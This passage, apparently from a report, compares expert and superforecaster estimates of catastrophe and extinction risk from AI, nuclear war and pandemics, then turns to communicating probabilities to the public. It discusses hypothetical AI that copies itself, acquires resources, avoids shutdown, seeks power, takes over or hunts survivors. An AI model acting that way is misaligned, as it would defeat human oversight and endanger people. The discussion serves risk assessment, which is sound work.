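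The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, did not choose between the two sides. The committee did no modelling itself but proposed four wars for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It noted that some earlier studies had assumed countries would use their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. It found that the uncertainty grows at every step from the explosions to the famine, and judged it greatest for the fires and for how people would respond. For example, nobody knows how well a modern city burns after an explosion has turned much of it to rubble. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

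How people respond to a nuclear winter could change the death toll by billions. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes research on foods that could replace failed harvests, and *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines whether New Zealand could feed itself on hardy crops if all its trade stopped. No one can test these plans under real conditions. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* acknowledges that such work has to rely on climate models because no one has observed a nuclear winter.

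Extinction is much less likely than catastrophe, even if the most alarming famine models are right. More than 5 billion deaths would still leave about 3 billion people alive. Famine also tends to limit itself, since there are fewer people to share the remaining food. Ross cites research in which a war between the United States and Russia cools the Earth at least as much as the coldest part of the last Ice Age. People survived that period with stone tools, although the cold came on far more slowly. Some countries in the Southern Hemisphere would probably escape direct attack, and the soot would eventually clear.

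None of this makes extinction impossible. Willis and colleagues say severe ecological damage from a nuclear war could cause it, and the National Academies did not study radioactive fallout. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave survivors much less able to deal with another threat. The superforecasters in the XPT gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100 and a less than 0.1% chance of causing extinction.

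Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that war could pose a greater extinction risk than natural causes even if each war had only a small chance of killing everyone. If that chance was 1 in 1,000 for a nuclear war, and Kennedy's lower estimate of a one in three chance of war was right, the chance of extinction in 1962 was about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes. But the 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption they made for the calculation, not the output of a model.

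### Pandemics

Natural pandemics have a long record, but very few have been large enough to count as global catastrophes. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. The Black Death, nearly seven centuries ago, may have killed 10%. One pandemic that deadly in 675 years suggests a chance of about 10% by 2100, but this is a poor estimate. Counting from the disaster itself makes such disasters look more common than they are. Doctors can also now treat plague with antibiotics, which lowers the risk, but there are far more people today and they travel much more, which raises it.

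European diseases contributed to the deaths of about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after 1492. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic alone could cause human extinction. The disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. Among other species, infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

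An engineered pathogen might not have the same limits. In nature, a virus that kills its hosts quickly often has less time to spread, but someone could try to design one that stays hidden for weeks before killing. One paper that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins discuss calls this a "stealth" pandemic and contrasts it with a "wildfire" pandemic, which spreads so fast that essential workers stay at home and supplies of food, water and power fail.

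Few people would want to cause mass death, but some have tried. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with apocalyptic beliefs, tried to make an anthrax weapon and killed people with nerve gas in the 1990s. Several countries also had large biological weapons programmes in the past. These cases show that the motive exists, but they can't be used to estimate how often engineered pathogens will cause pandemics, because no such pandemic has been confirmed.

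Estimates of extinction risk from engineered pathogens vary widely. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called the risk "extremely low" in 2017, while Ord put it at 1 in 30 for the coming century. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe rather than extinction alone, but that probably explains only part of the difference. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised Ord's estimate as too high.

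The best evidence on how AI changes the risk comes from a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, and fell to about 0.4% with the addition of safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

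Over ten years, 0.3% a year comes to about 3%, and 1.5% to about 14%. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do so well on the test before 2030, but later testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 model already had by April 2025. The higher figure is therefore more relevant, unless the safeguards are in place. The experts might also have changed their minds about what the test shows after a model passed it and no epidemic followed.

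The study covers much smaller disasters than most AI forecasts do. Its threshold is 100,000 deaths, whereas a global catastrophe would kill 800 million people, 8,000 times as many.

An epidemic caused with the help of AI could count as either a pandemic or an AI disaster. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) argues that AI changes the speed and scale of older threats, including nuclear and biological ones, and also adds a new one. Anyone who adds up separate estimates for each threat may therefore count the same disaster twice.

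### Counting and judgement

Like AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear wars between two nuclear-armed powers have no historical frequency on which to base an estimate. Every specific estimate of human extinction from a human-made threat depends on judgement at some point. A reader who rejects all AI forecasts for lack of past cases should also reject the figures for these other threats.

The evidence about the risk from AI is still weaker than the evidence about most of the other threats. Researchers can measure how soot absorbs sunlight, how carbon dioxide traps heat and how a virus spreads, and disagree only about the remaining steps. Willis and colleagues found little data or rigorous modelling for AI, and called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain". The table gives the figures for each threat. Those for AI are the medians from the XPT and LEAP.

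| Threat | Event or catastrophe | Extinction | What the estimates rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| All natural causes | No single estimate | Below about 0.11% per century, from 200,000 years of survival | Counting |
| Asteroid over 1 km | 1 in 120,000 for an impact in the next century | Lower still | Counting; models and judgement for deaths |
| Supereruption | About 0.7% per century for an eruption | Doubtful from a single eruption | Counting, with large gaps; judgement for deaths |
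| Climate change | Below 1% for warming over 4°C (Willis and colleagues) | About 0.1% per century for existential catastrophe (Ord) | Models for warming; judgement for the rest |
| Nuclear war | Negligible to over 80% for a war this century; 4% for a catastrophe by 2100 (XPT superforecasters) | Below 0.1% by 2100 (XPT superforecasters) | Judgement for war; disputed models for famine |
| Natural pandemic | One event near the 10% threshold in about 675 years | Very unlikely; no reliable figure | Counting for past deaths; judgement for extinction |
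| Engineered pandemic | 0.3% to 1.5% a year for 100,000 deaths | "Extremely low" to 1 in 30 per century (the higher figure is for existential catastrophe) | Judgement |
| AI | 5% for a catastrophe by 2100 (LEAP experts) | 0.38% (XPT superforecasters) to 3% (XPT AI specialists) by 2100 | Judgement |

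## Ranking AI against the other threats

Published estimates for AI, nuclear war and disease are hard to compare because different people made them, using different definitions. For a fair ranking, the same forecasters have to estimate how likely each threat is to cause the same outcome by the same date. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, the XPT, LEAP and AIRO come close to meeting these conditions.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's results on AI, lists the tournament's medians alongside Ord's estimates. The table adds figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up of the nuclear questions and from the 2026 forecasts it published for LEAP and AIRO. A dash means there is no separate figure.

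| Source | Event and horizon | AI | Nuclear weapons | Engineered disease | Natural disease | Other natural causes | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 16.7% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.0043% | 1% |
| XPT domain experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | 0.01% | – | 6% |
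| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Global catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.05% | 9.05% |
| XPT domain experts, 2022 | Global catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% | 0.85% | – | 20% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Global catastrophe by 2050 | 2% | – | – | – | – | 4.2% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Global catastrophe by 2100 | 5% | – | – | – | – | 10% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | Global catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | – | – | – | – | 8.5% |
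| AIRO, September 2026 | Global catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | – | – | – | – | 19% |

AI ranks first in all three rows about extinction or existential catastrophe, and the XPT's domain experts also rank it first for global catastrophe. AI accounts for well over half of the total in AIRO's forecasts, so no other single cause can rank higher. The exception is the superforecasters of 2022, who thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

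The sources disagree more about second place. Ord put the risk from engineered disease at 33 times the risk from nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered disease to cause extinction. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, and the superforecasters' is five times theirs, although Hadshar writes that they agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks. Ord gave climate change the same 0.1% as nuclear war. The other sources give no separate figure for climate change.

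The domain experts' figures should be compared with care, because each threat's figure comes from a different group: about 30 AI specialists for AI, 13 nuclear specialists for nuclear weapons, and only seven specialists in biological threats for disease. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that every group considered disease less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either outcome. But the disease specialists gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing extinction, nearly twice the nuclear specialists' figure for nuclear weapons. Seven answers are too few to decide whether engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons should rank second.

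A panel of economists also considered AI risk in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) mentions the extinction debate but then discusses the danger that the AI investment boom could end badly for the economy, so it does not belong in the table.

### Catastrophe and extinction give different orders

An editor could write two opposite but accurate headlines from the superforecasters' answers, "Nuclear war almost twice as big a threat as AI" for global catastrophe and "AI five times as big a threat as nuclear war" for extinction.

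Dividing each extinction forecast by the matching catastrophe forecast shows where the difference comes from. The result is roughly the chance that such a catastrophe, if it happened, would kill everyone. It is approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

| Cause of the catastrophe | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.9% | 6.9% |
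| Engineered disease | 1.3% | 33% |
| Natural disease | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was nearly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters expected people to survive a nuclear war in places unlikely to be bombed, such as the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. A virus also can't seek out people on islands it hasn't reached. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that forecasters gave AI the highest extinction risk because it could hunt down the survivors.

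A lower death threshold would change the comparison again. Superforecasters in the XPT also estimated the chance, by 2100, of a disease killing more than 1% of the world's population within five years. They put it at 4% for engineered pathogens and 3.6% for natural ones, several times their figures for diseases that kill 10%.

Members of the public hardly distinguished between the threats. In the XPT's public survey, college graduates gave a median 2% chance of extinction by 2100 from nuclear weapons, and the same from AI. They seem to have meant "unlikely, but possible" in both cases, rather than to have weighed the two risks and found them equal.

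### Near dates favour nuclear war

The ranking also depends on the deadline. The next table gives the XPT medians for AI and nuclear weapons at three dates. The specialists are again different people for each threat.

| Forecasters and date | AI catastrophe | Nuclear catastrophe | AI extinction | Nuclear extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
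| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Specialists, by 2030 | 0.35% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Specialists, by 2050 | 5% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| Specialists, by 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% | 0.55% |

For 2030, the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI one, and that extinction was ten times as likely to come from nuclear weapons as from AI. The specialists also put a nuclear catastrophe ahead for that date. This makes sense, because the missiles already exist and could be launched tomorrow, whereas in 2022 the AI that people feared was still hypothetical. AI moves ahead only at later dates, and the superforecasters never put it ahead for catastrophe.

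AIRO's forecasts from September 2026 show a similar pattern. AI accounts for a quarter of the total risk of catastrophe over the next 12 months (0.01% out of 0.04%), 43% by the end of 2030 and 71% by 2050. A headline that calls AI the greatest threat to humanity is therefore easier to defend for the middle of the century than for next year.

Probability is also not the only reason to put a threat first. Participants in the XPT were asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among ways of preventing these disasters, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of each, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI one. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the threats, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second in their final answers.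 Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded given what others were already doing, so an extra dollar would help most there.

### One disaster, two causes

Every ranking so far assumes that each disaster has one cause. But terrorists could use AI to design a virus, and the ranking can change depending on whether forecasters count that disaster under AI, bioterrorism, or both.

The way we classify pandemics caused by AI-designed viruses can change which threat ranks higher without changing the total risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic pandemic this century is 3%, and a third of that comes from viruses that nobody could have made without AI. Suppose the chance of any other kind of AI catastrophe is 2%. Pandemics lead by 3% to 2% if the AI-designed viruses count only as a pandemic risk, and AI leads by the same margin if they count only as an AI risk. If they count as both,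 the threats tie at 3%, and anyone who adds the two figures gets 6% when the true total is about 5%.

The forecasting studies don't fully settle where such a virus belongs. LEAP's question covers catastrophes directly caused by AI, and AIRO's covers those with AI as the "proximate" (immediate) cause. An attack by a terrorist following a chatbot's instructions would probably not count under either wording, but forecasters have to decide for themselves. The Lancet Commission, by contrast, classed AI-made biological weapons as malicious use of AI.

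The overlap between AI risk and pandemic risk could be large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic 1.2 percentage points higher if AI had the skills of leading virologists. That increase could be counted under either AI or pandemics.

An AI that released a virus on its own initiative would be even harder to classify. The XPT's biological experts gave engineered pathogens a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, but their median forecast for the number of biological attacks that kill more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimate with their forecasts of particular attacks, or may have been thinking of an attacker, such as an AI, other than the states and "non-state actors" that the questions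 covered.

If forecasters count disasters twice, their forecasts for the separate causes should add up to more than their forecast for all causes. But the superforecasters' extinction forecasts for the separate causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. They may have had other causes in mind, or people may be unable to keep such small numbers consistent from one question to the next.

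Asking about a catastrophe from any cause avoids the problem, because it counts each disaster once even if it has several causes. LEAP asked experts both this and the chance of a catastrophe from AI. Under rapid progress, the median estimates for 2100 were 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also divided each expert's AI figure by their figure for any cause. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

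The headline "Experts blame AI for two-thirds of catastrophic risk" would leave out the condition that progress is rapid, and two-thirds of 15% is only 10%. A larger share for AI also doesn't mean that the other threats have shrunk. The median total is five points higher than the AI figure both under rapid progress (15% and 10%) and in the forecasts that make no assumption about progress (10% and 5%). The experts seem to have added AI's risk to a fairly constant risk from other threats.

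Some of that pattern may come from how the experts classified disasters. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. A nuclear war in 2070, for example, would probably involve AI, at least in the warning systems. By that reasoning, AI's share could approach 100% without anyone becoming less safe, much as nearly every modern war involves electricity. Experts who gave AI a smaller share treated nuclear war and pandemics as serious dangers in their own right. So part of the difference between a 30% share and a 67% share may come from disagreement about what "caused by AI" means.

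### Twenty-two people and eight weeks of argument

Different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, since people who answer the same question still differ widely. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why by studying 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the study an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents work together on the question that divides them.

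Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried group were all domain experts, recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure the typical gap between experts and superforecasters.

Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. This could be extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Ord's because a permanent AI dictatorship over a large and prosperous population would not count.

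The participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, the sceptics' estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

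Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the stalemate. The organisers therefore looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a fairly good crux might move a worried person from 25% to about 6% if the answer is yes, or to about 30% if it is no. A different question might raise a sceptic's estimate from 1% to 3.4% or lower it to 0.4%. These changes are large, but the two people would still be far apart.

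One of the best questions for reducing the disagreement between the groups was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Theory seldom persuaded the sceptics, but they would take such a demonstration seriously. If years passed without one, the worried group would become a little less worried. On average, though, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

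Most of the other useful questions mattered to only one side. The worried group cared most about whether researchers would learn to align AI. The sceptics cared more about whether anyone would develop new lethal technologies or catch an AI system seeking power in harmful ways. AI's economic effects and its progress in many abilities, which fill much of the public debate, were not strong cruxes for either group. The rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 would therefore probably not have brought these 22 people closer to agreement by itself. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether people they respected changed their minds.

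The longer-term forecasts show more clearly where the two groups disagreed. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically useful mental work by 2100; the sceptics put the probability at 90% and the worried group at 88%. But they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

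Some sceptics thought AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do severe harm, and that people would still be needed for a long list of leftover tasks. They assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the history of other species, many of which died out when more intelligent humans arrived. Neither starting point is foolish, and eight weeks of evidence about AI could hardly prove either wrong.

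The groups disagreed less about policy than about probability. Many sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same response as a 25% chance.

The postmortem survey after the XPT also suggests that much of the gap between superforecasters and AI specialists concerns when the danger would come. Participants estimated the chance of extinction assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered had earlier put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. With the assumption, they put it at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The AI specialists went from 2% to 6% for 2100, and gave 7% for 2200. The specialists' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' for 2100 without the assumption, but little more than twice theirs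 for 2200 with it.

The later question's wording weakens this evidence. As Hadshar quotes it, the question asked for the probability of "human extinction" without naming AI as the cause. Superforecasters had already put extinction from any cause at 1% by 2100, so some may have given much the same answer as before.

### How hard is it to kill everyone?

One of the four main disagreements in the 2023 study was over how hard it would be to kill everyone. The others were over how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals and how well society will respond. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, the XPT's threshold, a disaster would have to kill more than 99.9999% of the world's 8 billion people. A disease that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000 alive, which is 160 times the threshold.

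Teams in the tournament pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that, worldwide, perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes with no contact with the outside world. They argued that an AI at war with humanity might have no more reason to pursue these people than people have to exterminate raccoons. Other forecasters replied that AI could invent weapons nobody has imagined, or could kill everyone without meaning to. For example, it might remove oxygen from the air to stop metal from rusting, or cool the planet to help its computers run.

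*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study published in May 2025, examines whether AI could use each of three disasters that people already fear to wipe out humanity. The three are nuclear war, a deliberately released pathogen and malicious geoengineering, which means altering the climate to do harm.

Michael Vermeer, who led the study, said in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war were, to him, more real and tangible concerns than AI doom. He also said that he and his colleagues put their scepticism aside to take the possibility seriously.

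RAND's researchers concluded that extinction by AI was possible but extremely difficult. According to The Sociable, RAND thought AI was unlikely at present to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause great devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make the decisions. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the researchers considered pandemics a bigger extinction threat than nuclear war or climate change. This ranking matches Ord's, not the superforecasters'. Vermeer called for stronger safety measures but did not want to stop AI research.

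"Extremely difficult" is a judgement about three methods, and it can't be converted into a percentage. It also doesn't cover other methods a far more capable AI might use, which are much of what worries the pessimists.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied that RAND had chosen the wrong starting point. It argued that AI systems already in control of the world wouldn't need a single overwhelming attack to wipe out humanity. People have carried out genocides with simple technology once they controlled a territory, and an AI that could not be removed would have billions of years to kill everyone.

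That reply is convincing about the very long run. If nobody can ever regain control, the survivors depend permanently on the AI's goals, and remote villages offer little protection. But the difficulty then lies in the takeover itself, since the AI first has to defeat or outwit every government. The reply also has little bearing on a forecast with a deadline. If AI takes over in 2060 and the last people die in 2300, a forecast of extinction by 2100 is wrong even though the takeover was an existential catastrophe. The difficulty of killing everyone is therefore a good reason to consider extinction this century much less likely than an AI takeover or a global catastrophe, but a much weaker reason to think that AI is safe.

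The difficulty of killing survivors in remote places is no reason to rank AI lower as an extinction threat. That difficulty applies to every threat, and it is greater for bombs and viruses, which can't search for survivors.

### Which side has to prove its case?

No technology has ever killed off humanity, so a sceptic can simply point to the past. Someone who expects AI to be different has to explain why, usually in several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 study thought the worried group relied more on long theoretical arguments because they had to argue against the historical record, whatever kind of argument they preferred.

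Another reader answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whichever side has to make them. This reader thought it was a bad sign that the worried group had failed to persuade people chosen for their good judgement. Worried people might also be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

A chain of reasoning by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Hadshar cites, shows how such arguments produce large disagreements. It has four steps, all by 2070:

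- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build and use it (80%).
- Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive (40%).
- Some of the systems in use seek power and do enormous damage, perhaps more than $1 trillion (65%).

Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65, or about 14%. Carlsmith's estimate for a full existential catastrophe was 5%. A sceptic who halved all four numbers would get less than 1%. Each disagreement would look modest, but the combined sixteenfold difference would be larger than the eightfold gap between the XPT's AI specialists and its superforecasters. To produce a gap as large as the one between 20% and 0.12%, the sceptic would have to divide each of the four numbers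 by about 3.6.

The calculation can also work against the sceptic. A third reader of the summary noted that the worried group had said survival itself "requires many things to go right". If survival depends on five safeguards, each with an 80% chance of working, the chance that all five work is only 33%. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the final outcome look unlikely, whether it is disaster or survival, so choosing which outcome requires many steps can decide the answer before anyone estimates a probability.

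Neither side should be presumed right. The historical record is good evidence about dangers humanity has faced many times, but it includes no machines more capable than people. But if one safeguard can make up for another's failure, they don't all have to work, so fewer things may have to go right than the worried group thinks.

### Who ends up on the panel

Selection could explain much of the remaining difference, especially if people choose to study a threat because they fear it. The nuclear forecasts are a small test of this. The 13 nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, and so did 45 XPT experts from other fields. The specialists gave a higher estimate for extinction, 0.55% against 0.19%. So specialists don't always give higher estimates for the threat they study, and exaggeration of their own subject can't be the only reason experts and superforecasters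 differ.

The selection of AI experts seems to have mattered more. The XPT's AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. Four years later, after faster progress than most people expected, LEAP's experts put it at 2% and 5%. Rapid progress is unlikely to have more than halved the danger, so the likelier explanation is that the two studies recruited different kinds of experts. The XPT advertised partly to organisations that work on existential risk.

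Not all of the XPT's experts knew AI well. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among those he met. He also found that many superforecasters in 2022 dismissed recent progress in AI as hype, an objection that has become less plausible since.

Using the forecasts of LEAP's experts instead of the XPT's would more than halve the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, but AI would still account for about half of the total risk. The superforecasters' ranking, which puts nuclear risk first, most needs updating, because they made it before ChatGPT existed and some of them were discounting progress that turned out to be real.

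## Stating the risk accurately to the public

A headline has room for about ten words, an official may read only one page of a briefing, and a worried friend wants a short answer. The quickest way to shorten a probability is to replace it with a word such as "unlikely", but experiments with climate reports show that readers often misunderstand such words.

### Probability words

The IPCC gives each of its probability words a fixed meaning so that hundreds of scientists can use them in the same way. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand these words. In the study, 223 volunteers read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and were asked what probability the scientists had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could also look up the official definitions, and the rest saw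 a numerical range beside each word.

| Term | Official meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean about one in three, the same as "unlikely". Some sentences had two negatives, such as "very unlikely" followed by "will not continue", which probably added to the confusion. Putting numbers beside the words cut the share of interpretations outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Letting people look up the definitions helped only slightly.

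Budescu later repeated the test with more than 11,000 people in 24 countries. Fordham University, where he works, reports that most of them took "very likely" to mean around 70%. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people read the terms as the panel intended, and that 40%, still a minority, did when they also saw numbers.

Two phrases can also suggest the same probability but leave different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people, comparing "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small possibility". People took both to mean roughly 20%. But when some participants had to complete a sentence about a flood, 97% of those who read that it was "unlikely" chose a reason why it wouldn't happen, compared with 20% of those who read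 that there was "a small possibility" of one.

In one experiment with newspaper headlines about the climate in 2050, readers thought more scientists would agree with a forecast when the headline called the outcome "a small possibility" rather than "unlikely". In another experiment, a range of 10–33% worked as well as "a small probability". The effect on concern was less consistent. The wording made no difference in one experiment, but in another, readers were more concerned about warming after the positive wording. Juanchich and colleagues also cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability".

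Marie Juanchich argues in the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025) that a 20% chance of extreme sea-level rise is too serious for communities to ignore, and that calling it "unlikely" may lead them to do so. The same is true of human extinction, even at much lower probabilities. But calling extinction from AI "a small possibility" instead may make readers think that experts agree about the risk, and they don't.

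The panel's terms are also too coarse for this dispute. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which is "exceptionally unlikely", the panel's term for anything below 1%. The AI specialists put it at 3%, which is "very unlikely". A one-in-a-billion risk would also be "exceptionally unlikely", so readers can see the differences only if the writer gives the numbers.

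### Denominators, dates and ranges

Numbers can mislead too. Kimihiko Yamagishi found in 1997 that people rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. They seem to have paid more attention to the number of deaths than to the size of the group. Readers have a similar difficulty with "1 in 32" and "1 in 360", because the larger denominator means the smaller risk. Using the same denominator throughout avoids both problems.

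The time span matters as much. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein pointed out in 1978 that an American's chance of dying on a single car journey was about 1 in 3.5 million, but about 1 in 100 over a lifetime of driving. People who considered the lifetime risk viewed seat belts more favourably. Both figures are equally correct, so a writer should choose the period that fits the decision and state it.

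Some writers leave out ranges for fear of looking ignorant. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested how ranges affect readers' trust, partly on the BBC News website, and found that a numerical range reduced trust only a little. Vague verbal warnings that a figure was uncertain reduced it more. Their ranges were for things that statisticians measure, such as unemployment, so trust might fall further with a range as wide as the one for AI. Budescu and colleagues found that readers notice the width of a range and give narrower estimates when they see a narrower one.

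They also advised scientists to define the event before giving its probability. Two readers told in a forecast that a "large abrupt" change in ocean currents is "very unlikely" may disagree about what counts as large, even if they agree on what "very unlikely" means. "Doom" and "catastrophe" are ambiguous in the same way.

A forecast that changes every week should also be reported with its date. AIRO's first forecast of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 was 6%. About two weeks later, the economist and journalist Harford (2026) reported the forecast as less than 5% in *The problem with P(doom)*. The models may have changed their forecasts by then, but readers who saw both figures without dates would think one was a mistake.

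A briefing could put all this together in a few sentences:

In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with good records put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 38 in 10,000, while AI specialists put it at 300 in 10,000. The first group put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at about 7 in 10,000. These are judgements that nobody can check against past cases.

The nuclear comparison is fair because the same people answered both questions. The last sentence is needed because "38 in 10,000" sounds like a count of observed outcomes.

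Even an accurate number may not help an official decide what to do. Harford describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what kinds of machine would supply it. The company needed to know about laptops and game consoles. Similarly, an official choosing between rules for DNA companies and rules for AI laboratories needs to know which route to disaster the forecasters had in mind.

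### Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the Torino scale

Astronomers have the best-developed system for telling the public about an unlikely disaster. They grade each threatening asteroid or comet from 0 to 10 by both the chance of a collision and the damage it would do. *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* attaches advice to most levels.

| Level | Colour | Meaning | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Almost no chance of a collision, or an object too small to matter | None |
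| 1 | Green | A routine discovery | No cause for public concern |
| 2–4 | Yellow | A close pass; at levels 3 and 4, at least a 1% chance of local or regional destruction | Astronomers should pay attention, and at levels 3 and 4 so should the public if the date is less than ten years away |
| 5–7 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of regional or global disaster | Governments may need contingency plans |
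| 8–10 | Red | A certain collision, with local, regional or global damage | None |

Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology created the Torino impact scale in 1999 to inform people, but Adler (2005) reports in *Impact risk scale revised* that early warnings frightened them instead. The warnings also damaged NASA's credibility, because the agency seemed to predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next. Astronomers therefore softened the scale's wording to say that further observations would probably bring most objects down to level 0. They also changed the description of level 2 from "meriting concern" to no cause for concern.

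The revised scale had its biggest test in early 2025. A telescope in Chile had discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, on 27 December 2024. A month later, its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%, which put it at level 3. BBC Sky at Night Magazine lists the percentages that followed. The other two columns express the same chances differently.

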